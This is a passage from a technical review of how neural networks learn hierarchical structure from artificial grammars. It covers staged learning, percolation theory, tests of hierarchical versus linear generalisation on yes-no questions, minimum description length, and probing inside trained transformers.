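An extra token at the beginning or end of each sentence kept the network from relying on absolute position. The training set contained 95% of the 320,000 possible combinations of the four core tokens.

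In one run, they saved the network every 1,000 steps and looked at how its vectors for the P and Q tokens clustered. The two broad categories had separated by step 24,000, their halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. They then trained 100 more networks and measured how much probability each assigned to the correct broad, middle and narrow category at the Q position. On average, the probability rose first for the broad category, then for the middle one and then for the narrow one. They found the same sequence when they averaged ten networks for each of six word orders, which kept Q last and rearranged the other three categories.

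The probability curves are weaker evidence than they look. Q11 is part of Q1, and Q1 is part of Q, so a narrower category can never be more probable than a broader one, and the curves would come in this order for any learner. A fairer comparison would use the share of Q's probability on the correct half and the share of that half's probability on the correct quarter, because both start near 50%.

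One network's predictions show more convincingly that it grouped the Q tokens before it could tell them apart. After 15,000 steps, the 40 most probable tokens following M N1 P11 were exactly the 40 tokens of Q, but in no particular order. The network ranked some Q tokens that never occur after P11 above others that do.

A learner with no classes can still appear to learn classes first. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that a language model trained on text distinguishes classes of verbs early, then gradually learns how individual verbs behave. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) applied the same criteria to simulated learners that record each verb separately and share nothing between verbs. In one version, each verb's probabilities move smoothly from uniform to their true values. This learner appeared to learn classes first in 85% of 5,400 runs and individual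 verbs first in 12%.

This happens because the two tests have different thresholds. A learner passes the class test if it treats verbs of the same class as more alike than verbs of different classes, and even a tiny difference can be enough. It passes the test for individual verbs only if the differences between them exceed a fixed size. In the smooth learner, all the differences start tiny and grow together, so it usually passes the class test first. A second learner, which updates on actual observations, passed the tests in either order, depending on how strongly the first few observations affected it.

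This objection doesn't apply to the ranking that Wang and colleagues found, because a learner that kept a separate record for each context would have no reason to prefer an unseen Q token to an unseen N token. But the network may have learned the broad categories first because the language contains more clues to them. All three earlier tokens indicate that a Q is coming, only N and P indicate which half of Q, and only P indicates which quarter. The network was also extremely small, with one layer, one attention head and four numbers to represent each token, which left little room for fine distinctions.

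*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how a pattern's breadth could be connected to its strength. A table of which words follow which contexts can be split into separate patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. In a simplified corpus of children's stories, patterns for broad categories had larger singular values, and models learned those categories faster. The difference between verbs and other words is broader, for example, than differences of tense. The language of Wang and colleagues fits this account. In a table of how often each earlier token occurs with each Q token, the broad, middle and narrow patterns have singular values in the ratio √3 : √2 : 1. If N and M also signalled the quarter, all three patterns would have the same strength, so training on that version of the language would test whether breadth matters by itself.

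### Sudden gains from scattered facts

Strength and distance explain gradual progress through a hierarchy better than they explain why a network should suddenly handle combinations it has never seen. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied this sudden change in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, using a PCFG with added restrictions on which words may occur together, so that a *man* can walk but a *telephone* cannot. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, in ten classes. The network learned to generate sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and write sentences containing given words.

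The network began to produce grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly to doing so almost every time, and its performance on the other two tasks jumped shortly afterwards. For most of the first 10,000 or so steps, it matched entities with descriptive properties only slightly more often than the 10% expected by chance. It then began to improve steadily, reaching 30–35%. According to Lubana and colleagues, the network had by then seen too few of the pairs of entities and properties to score this well from memory.

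They explain the last transition with percolation theory, which describes how scattered connections join into a large network. Each entity and each property is a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever a training sentence pairs them. If *man* occurs with *walk* and *stoic*, and *lawyer* occurs with *walk*, then a path leads from *lawyer* through *walk* and *man* to *stoic*, and a learner could infer that *lawyer* can occur with *stoic*. With few lines, the dots form many small clusters. Once the number of random lines passes about √(E × K), for E entities and K properties, a large cluster begins to form and the number of possible inferences grows quickly.

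If each training step adds a similar number of lines, the transition should come after a number of steps proportional to √K. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties and found that the transition in descriptions shifted as predicted, while the learning of grammar was unaffected. But the model became able to unscramble descriptive sentences after a time proportional to K^1.5, and closer to K² when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for these higher exponents.

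The theory also predicts how the transition moves, but not when it occurs. A class in the main experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so about 400 random pairs out of 162,000 should be enough to start a large cluster. The network is trained on far more pairs than that in 10,000 steps, so it evidently needs repeated exposure to many pairs, or further training to use the paths. The early success with grammar does not require a special preference for general rules, because every sentence provides practice in grammar, while each of the 18,000 properties appears rarely.

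### Two hierarchies

A network that learns relations between nearby words before distant ones is moving up a hierarchy of parts, in which tokens make up phrases and phrases make up sentences. Learning broad categories before narrow ones means moving down a hierarchy of kinds, in which a motion verb is a kind of verb. A network can do both at once. After *the keys to the cabinet*, it might first learn that a verb is likely, then predict *is* because of the nearby noun *cabinet*, and finally predict *are* because the subject is *keys*. At the first step it learns what kind of word to expect, and at the last it learns to use a word further back.

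In most of these experiments, networks first learned the regularity that was strongest or most frequent. This explanation isn't circular, because strength can be determined without looking at what a network learns early. Yüksel and colleagues set the strengths before training, and singular values and the correlations in a random grammar can be calculated without training anything. These calculations don't show how much stronger one regularity must be before separate stages appear.

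### Staged or parallel

The conflict between staged and parallel learning is harder to resolve. Schulz and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, put it down to recursion and to the choice between predicting every token and only the last. The other experiments help to narrow this down:

| Study | Language | Tokens predicted | Progress measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and Wyart | Fixed tree | Last | Training-set size | Stages |
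| Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, dense | Fixed tree | Last | Steps | Stages |
| Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, sparse | Fixed tree | Last | Steps | One drop |
| Parley | Varying tree, fixed depth | Last | Steps | Stages |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Markov chain | All | Both | Stages |
| Wang and colleagues | Nested categories | All | Steps | Stages |
| Lubana and colleagues | PCFG with constraints on meaning | All | Steps | Stages |
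| Schulz and colleagues | Recursive PCFGs | All | Steps | Parallel |

Stages don't require training on only the last token, because three of these studies found them while training on every token. A finite tree is not enough to produce stages, because sparse grammars with the same tree produced a single drop. Whether progress is measured by training time or by amount of data doesn't explain much either. Yüksel and colleagues found that networks trained on small datasets completed only the early stages, so the stages that come late in training also need more data.

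Sparsity is the most promising explanation, because Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta changed it while keeping the tree, the task and the clock the same. The grammars of Schulz and colleagues are sparse in this sense. In their main example, two of the three subgrammars have two rules and the other has four. Their vocabularies are also small, and in dense grammars the plateau shortens quickly as the vocabulary shrinks. If the first stage takes time proportional to the vocabulary size V and the second takes time proportional to V³, the ratio of the second to the first is 16 times smaller with 12 symbols than with 48.

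The findings may also be compatible. Schulz and colleagues compare different parts of a sentence, whereas most of the studies that found stages follow how much context a network uses for one prediction. A network could learn three subgrammars at the same pace while using nearby tokens before distant ones in each. Plateaus at slightly different times for different tokens would then average out to a smooth curve. If the checkpoints still exist, researchers could test this without new training. They would pick individual positions, such as the token after a completed arithmetic expression, compute the entropy floors for short and long contexts, and check whether the loss at each position plateaued between them.

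If it did not, the next experiment should start from a dense grammar that is known to produce stages and test two changes, separately and together. One set of networks would train to predict all four tokens, another would train on a version of the grammar in which hidden symbols can produce copies of themselves, and a third would combine both changes. Every run would use the same number of symbols and the same training method, and would measure loss on the same kind of token. The floors would need to be recomputed for the recursive grammar, where one string can have several trees. If the plateau disappeared only when the networks predicted every token, the cause would be the prediction target, and if it disappeared only with recursion, the cause would be the grammar. If it remained under all these changes but disappeared whenever the rules became sparse, the parallel curves of Schulz and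 colleagues would most likely be a result of having so few rules. Adding rules to their recursive grammars should then produce stages.

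## Generalization tests: which rule a network has learned

A low loss shows that a network predicts the sentences of its language well, but not which rule it follows. If two rules make the same predictions on every training sentence, a network following either one will have the same training loss. Researchers therefore test networks on sentences where the rules make different predictions, or on strings much longer or more deeply nested than those in training.

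### Two rules for one question

The best-known test turns the dispute about yes-no questions into an experiment. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, used a small context-free grammar with 66 words to generate statements, and trained networks to turn them into questions. Moving the main clause's auxiliary is the hierarchical rule, and moving the first one is the linear rule. Most statements do not separate the two:

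```
Statement:          my walrus can giggle
Both rules:         can my walrus giggle?
```

A relative clause on the subject does:

```
Statement:          my walrus that will eat can giggle
Hierarchical rule:  can my walrus that will eat giggle?
Linear rule:        will my walrus that eat can giggle?
```

The training set contained no questions of this decisive kind. It did include statements with a relative clause on the subject, but only in a second task, which was to copy the statement unchanged. Without these examples, a network might fail the test simply because the sentence structure was unfamiliar. A token at the end of each statement indicated which task to perform.

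The best type of network got only about 13% of the decisive questions entirely right, because the networks dropped, repeated or confused words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word of each question, using statements with two different auxiliaries. On this measure, a network scores 0% if it always follows the linear rule and 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule.

They trained 1,200 recurrent networks, using 100 random starts for each combination of six designs and two versions of the language. The only design that strongly preferred the hierarchical rule was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with attention added. The random start also affected which rule a network learned. Most LSTMs with attention followed the linear rule, but one followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly.

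All six designs chose the main auxiliary more often in the version of the language where auxiliaries agree with their subjects. In *the walruses that the newt does confuse do high_five your peacocks*, the second auxiliary, *do*, agrees with *walruses*, although *newt* is closer. Evidence of hierarchy in one part of a grammar can thus influence which rule a network learns for another part.

### Preferences that did not carry over

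A network might prefer the right rule for questions without having any general preference for hierarchy. To check, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, added a task in which networks change past tense to present. For *my zebra by the yaks swam*, the hierarchical rule gives *swims*, which agrees with the subject, and the linear rule gives *swim*, which agrees with the nearest noun. Again, no training example separated the rules. The table gives the median share of hierarchical choices over 100 random starts:

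| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 2% | 4% |
| Simple recurrent network, attention based on content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, attention based on location | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, correct trees written into the text as brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured GRU, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured GRU, wrong trees | 5% | 7% |

The two sequential networks that usually chose the main auxiliary in questions always chose the nearest noun in the tense task, so they had no general preference for hierarchy. Performance on the question task depended partly on whether a network's memory was bounded. An LSTM's memory values can grow without limit, which makes it easy to count words and thus track linear position. Among networks with location-based attention, bounding these values raised the LSTM's score on questions from 5% to 43%, and removing the bounds from the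 GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

The tree-structured network combines words into phrases by following a tree that the experimenter supplies, and produces its output by following another. It succeeded on both tasks, but only with the correct trees. It learned the linear rule equally well from training data that contained decisive examples of it, so the trees did not force it to choose the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a human-like preference may require syntactic structure in the network itself, at least when the network learns from text alone.

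Transformers at first seemed to support this conclusion. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained small transformers on four tasks, including these two, with ten random starts each. On decisive questions, the median first-word score was 0.03%, the lowest of any design they tried. A third task was to negate sentences such as *because the cat will swim the bird will sing*. Nearly every network put *not* in the first clause instead of the main one. They concluded that the syntactic success of large transformers comes mainly from their huge training sets.

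### Late generalization and the training objective

Petty and Frank used early stopping, which ends training when scores stop improving on held-out sentences of the kinds seen in training. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks for 300,000 steps, with ten random starts for each network depth. At the best depth, the average score on decisive questions rose from below 40% at the early-stopping point to nearly 90%, and on the tense task from below 50% to nearly 80%. They called this delayed improvement "structural grokking", after the term for a similar delay on small arithmetic datasets. It happened most often in networks of intermediate depth, while those with very few or very many layers usually failed.

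Murty and colleagues blamed the earlier failures on early stopping and unsuitable depth, but they also used a different training objective. Petty and Frank trained their networks to predict only the output sentence, given the statement as input. Murty and colleagues trained ordinary language models, which also had to predict the words of the statement.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, isolated the effect of the training objective by comparing five objectives on five tasks, with five random starts each. Only language modelling gave high scores on every task, averaging about 75% on English questions. GRUs also came to prefer the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as language models, but not when trained only on the output. Changing the size and shape of the transformers did not bring any other objective up to the same level on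 English questions. The closest was a 12-layer model trained like a language model except that it had no loss on the statement. It averaged 60%, and three of its five runs were perfect, so predicting the statement helps but is not necessary.

Agreement may explain why training as a language model helps. A network that only has to copy a statement can reproduce *do* or *does* without knowing which noun is the subject. A language model has to predict the auxiliary, and when the subject has a relative clause, agreeing with the nearest noun often gives the wrong form. This explanation would fit the effect of agreement in the 2018 experiments. Training language models on the version of the language without agreement would test it.

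Ahuja and colleagues offer a more general explanation based on simplicity. They wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for sentences with agreement and scored each by how simple it was and how probable it made the training data. Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar scored higher, but failed to do so in a case where the linear grammar scored higher. This is a correlation across a few datasets and doesn't show how gradient descent would come to favour the simpler grammar.

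When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 decisive examples to the 100,000 training examples, the transformers generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps. The added examples made up about 9% of the data, far more than the 0.22% that Yang and colleagues counted in speech to children, so the result provides little evidence of how much a few such sentences would help a child.

### One average, several outcomes

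Some of the runs behind the 75% average reached 100% and others scored much lower, so the average does not describe a typical network. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) connects this variation to the training data. Networks gave stable results on decisive questions when they learned one general rule, whether hierarchical or linear. Whether a network memorized examples, behaved unstably or generalized depended on how diverse its training data was.

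A network may also follow neither rule. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on speech addressed to children. The transformers formed 87% of ordinary test questions without error, but their choices on decisive questions varied considerably with the pair of auxiliaries in the sentence. Both rules ignore which auxiliaries a sentence contains, so an average score would misrepresent such a network. Training on next-word prediction beforehand made LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and transformers less hierarchical. The benefit of the language-modelling objective may therefore depend on learning both tasks together, or on the artificial sentences.

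First-word scores also miss cases where a network begins with the right auxiliary but does not finish the question as the hierarchical rule requires. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) scored whole questions as well as first words. Its plain transformer favoured the hierarchical rule on the first word, but its complete questions matched the linear rule more often than the hierarchical rule. High first-word scores in earlier studies may therefore overstate how well networks had learned the hierarchical rule.

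DuSell and Cotterell mainly wanted to know whether a stack would help. They replaced the attention mechanism in one or two layers of a transformer with a stack that gradient descent can train without parse trees. The stack blends the results of several actions, such as pushing and popping, in proportions that the network computes. The more powerful of two versions tracks many possible sequences of actions at once, so it can maintain more than one analysis of an unfinished sentence.

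With one such layer, the network gave the correct complete question an average probability of 32%, where earlier sequential networks typically scored 0%. The tree-structured network of 2020 got 69% of complete questions right, but it was given the correct trees. On a version of the tense task, every transformer, with or without a stack, still tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. Murty and colleagues, by contrast, reported that transformers succeeded late in training on the original tense task. The new networks had about 200,000 parameters, compared with 12 million in the networks Ahuja and colleagues used for the tense task, and they were not trained long past convergence. Size, training time or the change in the task could explain the different results.

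These results show that a network can prefer the hierarchical rule without being given ready-made trees, and that transformers don't always generalize linearly. But none of these networks learns as reliably as a child, whose choice of rule doesn't depend on a lucky random start and carries over from questions to agreement.

### Nesting beyond the training data

A network can also apply the right rule to familiar sentences and lose it in deeper ones. Schulz and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and a bracket language, written here with simplified names:

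```
S → ( T )  0.7      S → S S  0.3
T → ( T )  0.8      T → a    0.2
```

The researchers lengthened the context either by adding completed pairs, as in *(a)(a)(a)*, or by opening more brackets without closing them, as in *((((*. The network's error stayed low as the number of completed pairs grew, but rose with the number of open brackets, reaching about 0.16–0.17 at 200. Putting material before the open brackets made almost no difference, even when that material was ungrammatical.

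This failure occurs on a prediction that requires almost no memory. After an opening bracket, the next symbol is another opening bracket with probability 0.8 and *a* with probability 0.2, however many brackets are already open. A network that used only the last symbol would be right at every depth, but a long, unfamiliar run of brackets changed the transformer's prediction. Schulz and colleagues suspect that such failures reflect the difficulty of finding the right parameters by gradient descent rather than the limits of what a transformer can represent, though they leave the question open. For this prediction they are almost certainly right, because a small transformer can easily represent a rule about the last symbol. Predicting what follows *((((a))))* would be a harder test, because the network has to track whether any brackets are still open.

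Deep strings are very rare in training. The chance that a bracketed group reaches a given depth falls by a fifth with each level:

| Depth reached | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13% |
| 50 | about 1 in 56,000 |
| 200 | about 5 in 10²⁰ |

A complete string of depth 200 would also need at least 401 symbols, and the network accepts only 256. Rarity alone cannot explain the contrast, because a sentence that begins with fifty copies of *(a)* is far less likely than one that reaches depth 50. Unlike a long run of opening brackets, the fifty copies repeat a short pattern that the network has learned well.

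Networks can cope better with new arrangements of brackets at familiar depths. Murty and colleagues trained transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep, and tested them on patterns of opening and closing absent from the training strings. Accuracy on the new patterns kept improving long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. This test does require memory, because the network had to choose the right closing bracket for one opened at least ten symbols earlier.

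### Does the objective favour the exact rule?

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, argue that such errors come from the training objective itself, under which an approximate network can score better than an exact one. If so, more training would not necessarily fix them.

They used the language aⁿbⁿ. After each *a*, the grammar adds another with probability 0.7 and switches to *b*s with probability 0.3. They built an LSTM by hand that adds 1 to a counter for every *a* and subtracts 1 for every *b*, so it gives the correct probabilities for any n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size, with three hidden units, under 3,360 combinations of settings, including random starts. The network with the best validation loss had trained on strings with n up to 21. It handled every string up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it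 began to predict the end of the string one *b* too early. On all strings up to n = 1,500, it got 77.3% of the fully predictable symbols right.

The exact network and this trained network had almost the same training loss, 0.358. A network trained without early stopping had a slightly lower loss, 0.357, although its test accuracy was only 65%. A small example shows how an incorrect network can have a lower training loss than the exact one. Suppose ten training strings have at least twelve *a*s, and by chance five of them switch to *b*s right after the twelfth, when the expected number under the grammar is three. The exact probabilities give a total loss of 7.80 nats on these ten choices. A network that has memorized the accidental 50–50 split has a loss of 6.93 nats.

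Regularization is supposed to prevent this kind of overfitting. The usual methods penalize the absolute size of the network's weights (L1) or their squares (L2). Both treat large weights as complex, even when the numbers are simple to write down, and the exact LSTM needs weights above 100 to hold its gates fully open or closed. With the weakest L2 penalty that Lan and colleagues considered, the exact LSTM's penalized loss was about 37,000, compared with 42 for the best trained network.

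Lan and colleagues propose minimum description length (MDL) instead. It chooses the network H that minimizes

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the training data D using the network's predictions. The second term is the ordinary training loss, added up over the data and measured in bits. Each weight is written as a fraction, and simpler fractions have shorter codes; 2/5, for example, takes 13 bits. In the example above, memorizing the accidental split would save only 1.3 bits of data, so it would not be worth even one extra weight of that length. The exact network scored about 3,900 bits in total, and the trained one about 5,900. The grammar comparison by Ahuja and colleagues weighs the same two things, since a simpler grammar counts as more probable in advance.

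The evidence that the exact network is an optimum under MDL covers only nearby networks. Lan and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices of the space of possible weights, and they acknowledge that an inexact network elsewhere could score better. Gradient descent cannot minimize description length directly, because a slight change in a weight can abruptly change the length of the fraction that encodes it. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues had therefore used an evolutionary search, which changes networks at random and keeps those with better scores. The search found small networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and several other languages, and the researchers proved that these networks work on strings of any length.

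### Starting from a perfect network

To separate the objective from the difficulty of the search, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, began with exact networks for six languages and checked whether further optimization would keep them. In one experiment, an evolutionary search could change both the weights and the structure. The table shows how far the test loss of the selected network was above the lowest possible value in four of the languages:

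| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Simple English with relative clauses | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(Values can fall slightly below zero because the test set is finite.) MDL did best in all six languages, but much of the excess loss under the other objectives came from letting the networks grow. When the search could change only the weights, the excess loss was at most 1.3% in the three simplest languages. Gradient descent also moved exact networks away from the correct solution in the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could apply it.

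MDL did not always keep the exact rule either. For two kinds of bracket, it replaced an exact network of 579 bits with an inexact one of 327. This made the network 252 bits shorter and added only about 9 bits to the encoding of the training data. If that addition grew in proportion to the data, the exact network would give the shorter total once the training set was about 29 times as large. In the English fragment, the selected network gave zero probability to at least one symbol that can occur. An objective that rewards brevity favours the true rule only if the data contain enough evidence to outweigh the rule's extra length.

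### What the objective asks for

Ordinary training pushes a network towards a good match to a distribution of strings. A network can achieve this without being exact on every string, because long or deep strings contribute almost nothing to the distribution. In the aⁿbⁿ grammar, only about one string in 200 billion has 73 or more *a*s. With unlimited fresh data, memorizing chance patterns would no longer help, and the exact grammar would have the lowest possible loss. But a network that failed only from n = 73 onwards would be so close to that minimum that training would do almost nothing to correct it.

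People also have trouble with deeply nested sentences. Most readers lose track of *the cat the dog the boy owns chases runs*, though it has only two clauses nested inside the main one. Linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than a missing rule, partly because readers can work out such sentences with time and paper. Limited memory might also explain the LSTM's drifting counter. It does not explain the transformer's errors on open brackets, because the correct prediction there depends only on the last symbol. It also does not explain errors on the question test, because the decisive sentences are short and children apply the right rule to them.

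## Measurements inside the network during training

Two networks can give the same answers to test sentences but compute them in different ways. Researchers therefore also measure activity inside the network, usually after training and sometimes at several checkpoints or training-set sizes.

### Probes, swaps, attention and ablation

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a hidden property of a sentence from a network's activity, while the network stays frozen. In the small grammar used earlier to explain the Random Hierarchy Model, A can become *a a* or *b c*, and a probe might be trained to name the hidden symbol above the first two tokens. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains that information, though the network may not use it. Many probes are linear, meaning they only take weighted sums, because a more powerful probe might work out the answer itself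 from a record of the tokens in the activity. Even a linear probe can do fairly well on an untrained network, so researchers need a baseline. Tony Plate raised the same problem when he warned Elman about averaged activity.

In the swap test described earlier, replacing *a a* with *a b* changes the hidden symbol from A to B, while replacing it with *b c* leaves the symbol as A. If a layer has kept only the hidden symbol, its activity should change after the first swap but not the second. A successful probe cannot show that the layer has discarded the choice of tokens, because the activity could contain both the symbol and that choice.

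Attention weights show how much each position draws on each earlier one. They are easy to plot, but a large weight does not show what information the network took from a position or whether the prediction depended on it. Researchers test for dependence by ablation, which means disabling a component, for example by replacing an attention head's output with its average, and measuring how much the loss rises. This can show that one trained network relies on the component. To learn whether every network needs something like it, researchers have to train new networks without it.

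### The inside algorithm

To judge whether a network's activity resembles parsing, researchers need a parsing algorithm for comparison. The inside algorithm calculates the probability that a hidden symbol produces a given stretch of a sentence. Take the sentence *watch dogs with telescopes* and this grammar:

```
S → V N     0.8        V → watch        1.0
S → S M     0.2        W → with         1.0
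N → N M     0.1        N → dogs         0.5
M → W N     1.0        N → telescopes   0.4
```

The sentence has two trees. Either the watcher uses the telescopes or the dogs have them. The algorithm starts with single words and works up to longer stretches, storing each result for later use:

| Stretch | Symbol | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| watch | V | from the rule | 1 |
| dogs | N | from the rule | 0.5 |
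| with | W | from the rule | 1 |
| telescopes | N | from the rule | 0.4 |
| watch dogs | S | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| with telescopes | M | 1 × 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |
| dogs with telescopes | N | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.02 |
| whole sentence | S | 0.8 × 1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.048 |

The last row adds the two trees, which have probabilities of 0.016 (the dogs have the telescopes) and 0.032 (the watcher uses them). In general, for a hidden symbol A and the stretch from word i to word j,

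$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}P(A\to B\,C)\;\alpha(B,i,k)\;\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

Dynamic programming solves each small problem once and reuses the answer. This saves computation because the number of possible trees can grow exponentially with sentence length, while the number of stretches of words grows only as the square of the length.

A companion calculation, the outside algorithm, gives the probability of everything around a stretch of words. For *dogs with telescopes* this is 0.8, which comes from the rule S → V N and the word *watch*. Multiplying it by the inside probability of 0.02 gives 0.016, a third of the sentence's total probability, so these three words have a one-in-three chance of forming a unit.

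Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that, for text generated by a PCFG, the two calculations also give the best possible prediction of a missing word. In *watch ___ with telescopes*, for example, *dogs* should get a probability of 0.56. However, a network could arrive at the same predictions by some other method.

### Trees inside trained networks

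In *Physics of Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Allen-Zhu and Li designed grammars that are hard to parse without dynamic programming. Their hardest grammar has seven levels, counting the root and the tokens, and a typical string has about 250 tokens. Each level below the root has only three symbols, so short sequences of tokens are highly ambiguous. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers to predict the next token.

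Linear probes on the last layer could predict the hidden symbols above each token in the parse tree. For a version of the network that uses relative positions, accuracy on the hardest grammar was 92.9% or higher at every level. For an untrained network, it ranged from 45% to 71%. Even the untrained scores are well above the one in three expected from guessing, partly because some symbols can be predicted from position alone. In one of the grammars, for example, three of the root's four rules start with the same symbol.

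This probe could combine activity from the whole string, including tokens after the one in question. A stricter version used only the activity at a single token and its immediate neighbours. It still worked at the last token of each hidden symbol's stretch, the earliest point at which a left-to-right network could store a complete result.

The attention weights depended mostly on the distance between tokens. After Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average weight for each distance, they found that tokens at the end of one stretch also attended to tokens at the end of neighbouring stretches. Dynamic programming requires this kind of access. For example, to combine *watch dogs* with *with telescopes*, a network that has reached *telescopes* must read the result stored at *dogs*.

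But a network can learn these grammars without this attention pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a transformer whose heads always averaged equally over a fixed number of preceding tokens, regardless of the sentence. On the hardest grammar, its divergence per token was 0.0011, which is lower than standard GPT-2's 0.0046 but higher than the 0.0004 of the network with relative positions. Probes recovered the hidden symbols from it as accurately as from the network with relative positions. The probe results are therefore better evidence that these networks represent the tree than the attention patterns are. Allen-Zhu and Li consider it nearly impossible to identify the exact algorithm, since there are exponentially many ways to carry out the same dynamic program.

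Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to fill in masked words in text from a PCFG fitted to English. Sentences from such a grammar have syntax but no coherent meaning, so the networks could not use meaning in place of syntax. The trees recovered by the best linear probe scored 71 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missing and spurious units. The inside-outside algorithm, which uses the true grammar, scored 82. On the input vectors, before any layer had combined information from different words, the probe score was below 41.

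Probes could also estimate the probability that a stretch of words forms a unit. For ten-word stretches, a two-layer probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the algorithm's values, compared with 0.51 for a linear probe. To see how much a probe can learn by itself, Zhao and colleagues gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict the labels. On the ninth layer, the linear probe was right 80% of the time about a property of the tree and 60% of the time about the random labels. The two-layer probe was right 81% and 69% of the time. Its advantage was much larger on the random labels, which it could only memorize, so its higher correlations probably overstate what the network had computed.

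### One level at a time

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their probes every 2,500 training steps. The table gives the probe accuracy for standard GPT-2, counting levels upward from the tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li do not say which grammar they used, but the final values match those for the hardest one, so the untrained baseline in the table comes from that grammar too.

| Level | Untrained | 2,500 steps | 25,000 steps | 50,000 steps | End (100,000) |
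|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 49.9% | 84.2% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 44.6% | 57.2% | 90.6% | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 84.4% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 68.7% | 74.4% | 80.5% | 85.9% |

After 2,500 steps, the network had nearly mastered the lowest level, but the probes did hardly any better on the top two levels than they had on an untrained network. Without that baseline, 68.7% at level 5 would look like early progress. Learning also overlapped across levels, with level 3 still improving while levels 4 and 5 rose. These figures come from a single training run.

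Cagnetta and Wyart applied the swap test to four-layer convolutional networks trained on a grammar with four levels, 16 symbols per level and four rules per symbol. For this grammar, their formula predicts that correlations at the first three levels become detectable at about 85, 1,400 and 22,000 training sentences. They measured how much each layer's activity changed when they replaced a hidden symbol, and how much it changed when they kept the symbol but resampled its rule. In networks trained on little data, both swaps had similar effects. Around each predicted training set size, resampling the rule at that level came to have almost no effect on the higher layers, while replacing the symbol still changed their activity. The loss dropped at the same sizes.

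The first layer stayed sensitive to the choice of tokens because its units have too few weights to treat all synonyms alike. Before the nonlinear step, each unit computes a weighted sum of two tokens. The weights must meet three conditions for this sum to be the same for all four synonyms of a symbol, or 48 conditions for 16 symbols. Each unit has only 32 weights, one for each token in each of two positions. The first layer can help group the synonyms, but a further layer is needed to finish grouping them.

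Both of these networks learned from grammars with equally likely rules, so the stages might depend on that design. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) used a fixed tree with 16 tokens and very unequal rule probabilities, so the correlations between tokens did not fall in sharp steps with distance. They also built simplified versions of the language in which tokens were correlated only within blocks of two, four or eight, apart from a shared dependence on the root. For each version, they could calculate the best possible predictions with belief propagation, which computes the same probabilities as the inside and outside algorithms when the tree's shape is fixed.

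They trained a four-layer transformer on the full language to fill in one masked token at a random position. Early in training, its predictions were closest to those of the predictor that uses only the dependence on the root. Later, its predictions matched those of the predictors for larger and larger blocks, and finally those of the predictor for the full tree. Learning can therefore happen in stages even when the rules aren't equally likely, the correlations have no sharp steps, and the network has to predict tokens throughout the sentence.

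In the trained network, a probe on each layer could identify the hidden symbols up to about the level of the tree with the same number as the layer, and did worse on higher levels. Attention also followed the tree, combining small blocks in early layers and larger ones in later layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues hand-designed a four-layer transformer that performs the exact calculation, which shows that four layers are enough, but they do not claim that the trained network works the same way. Their evidence about training comes from the network's predictions, so it does not show whether each layer began to represent its level when the predictions improved.

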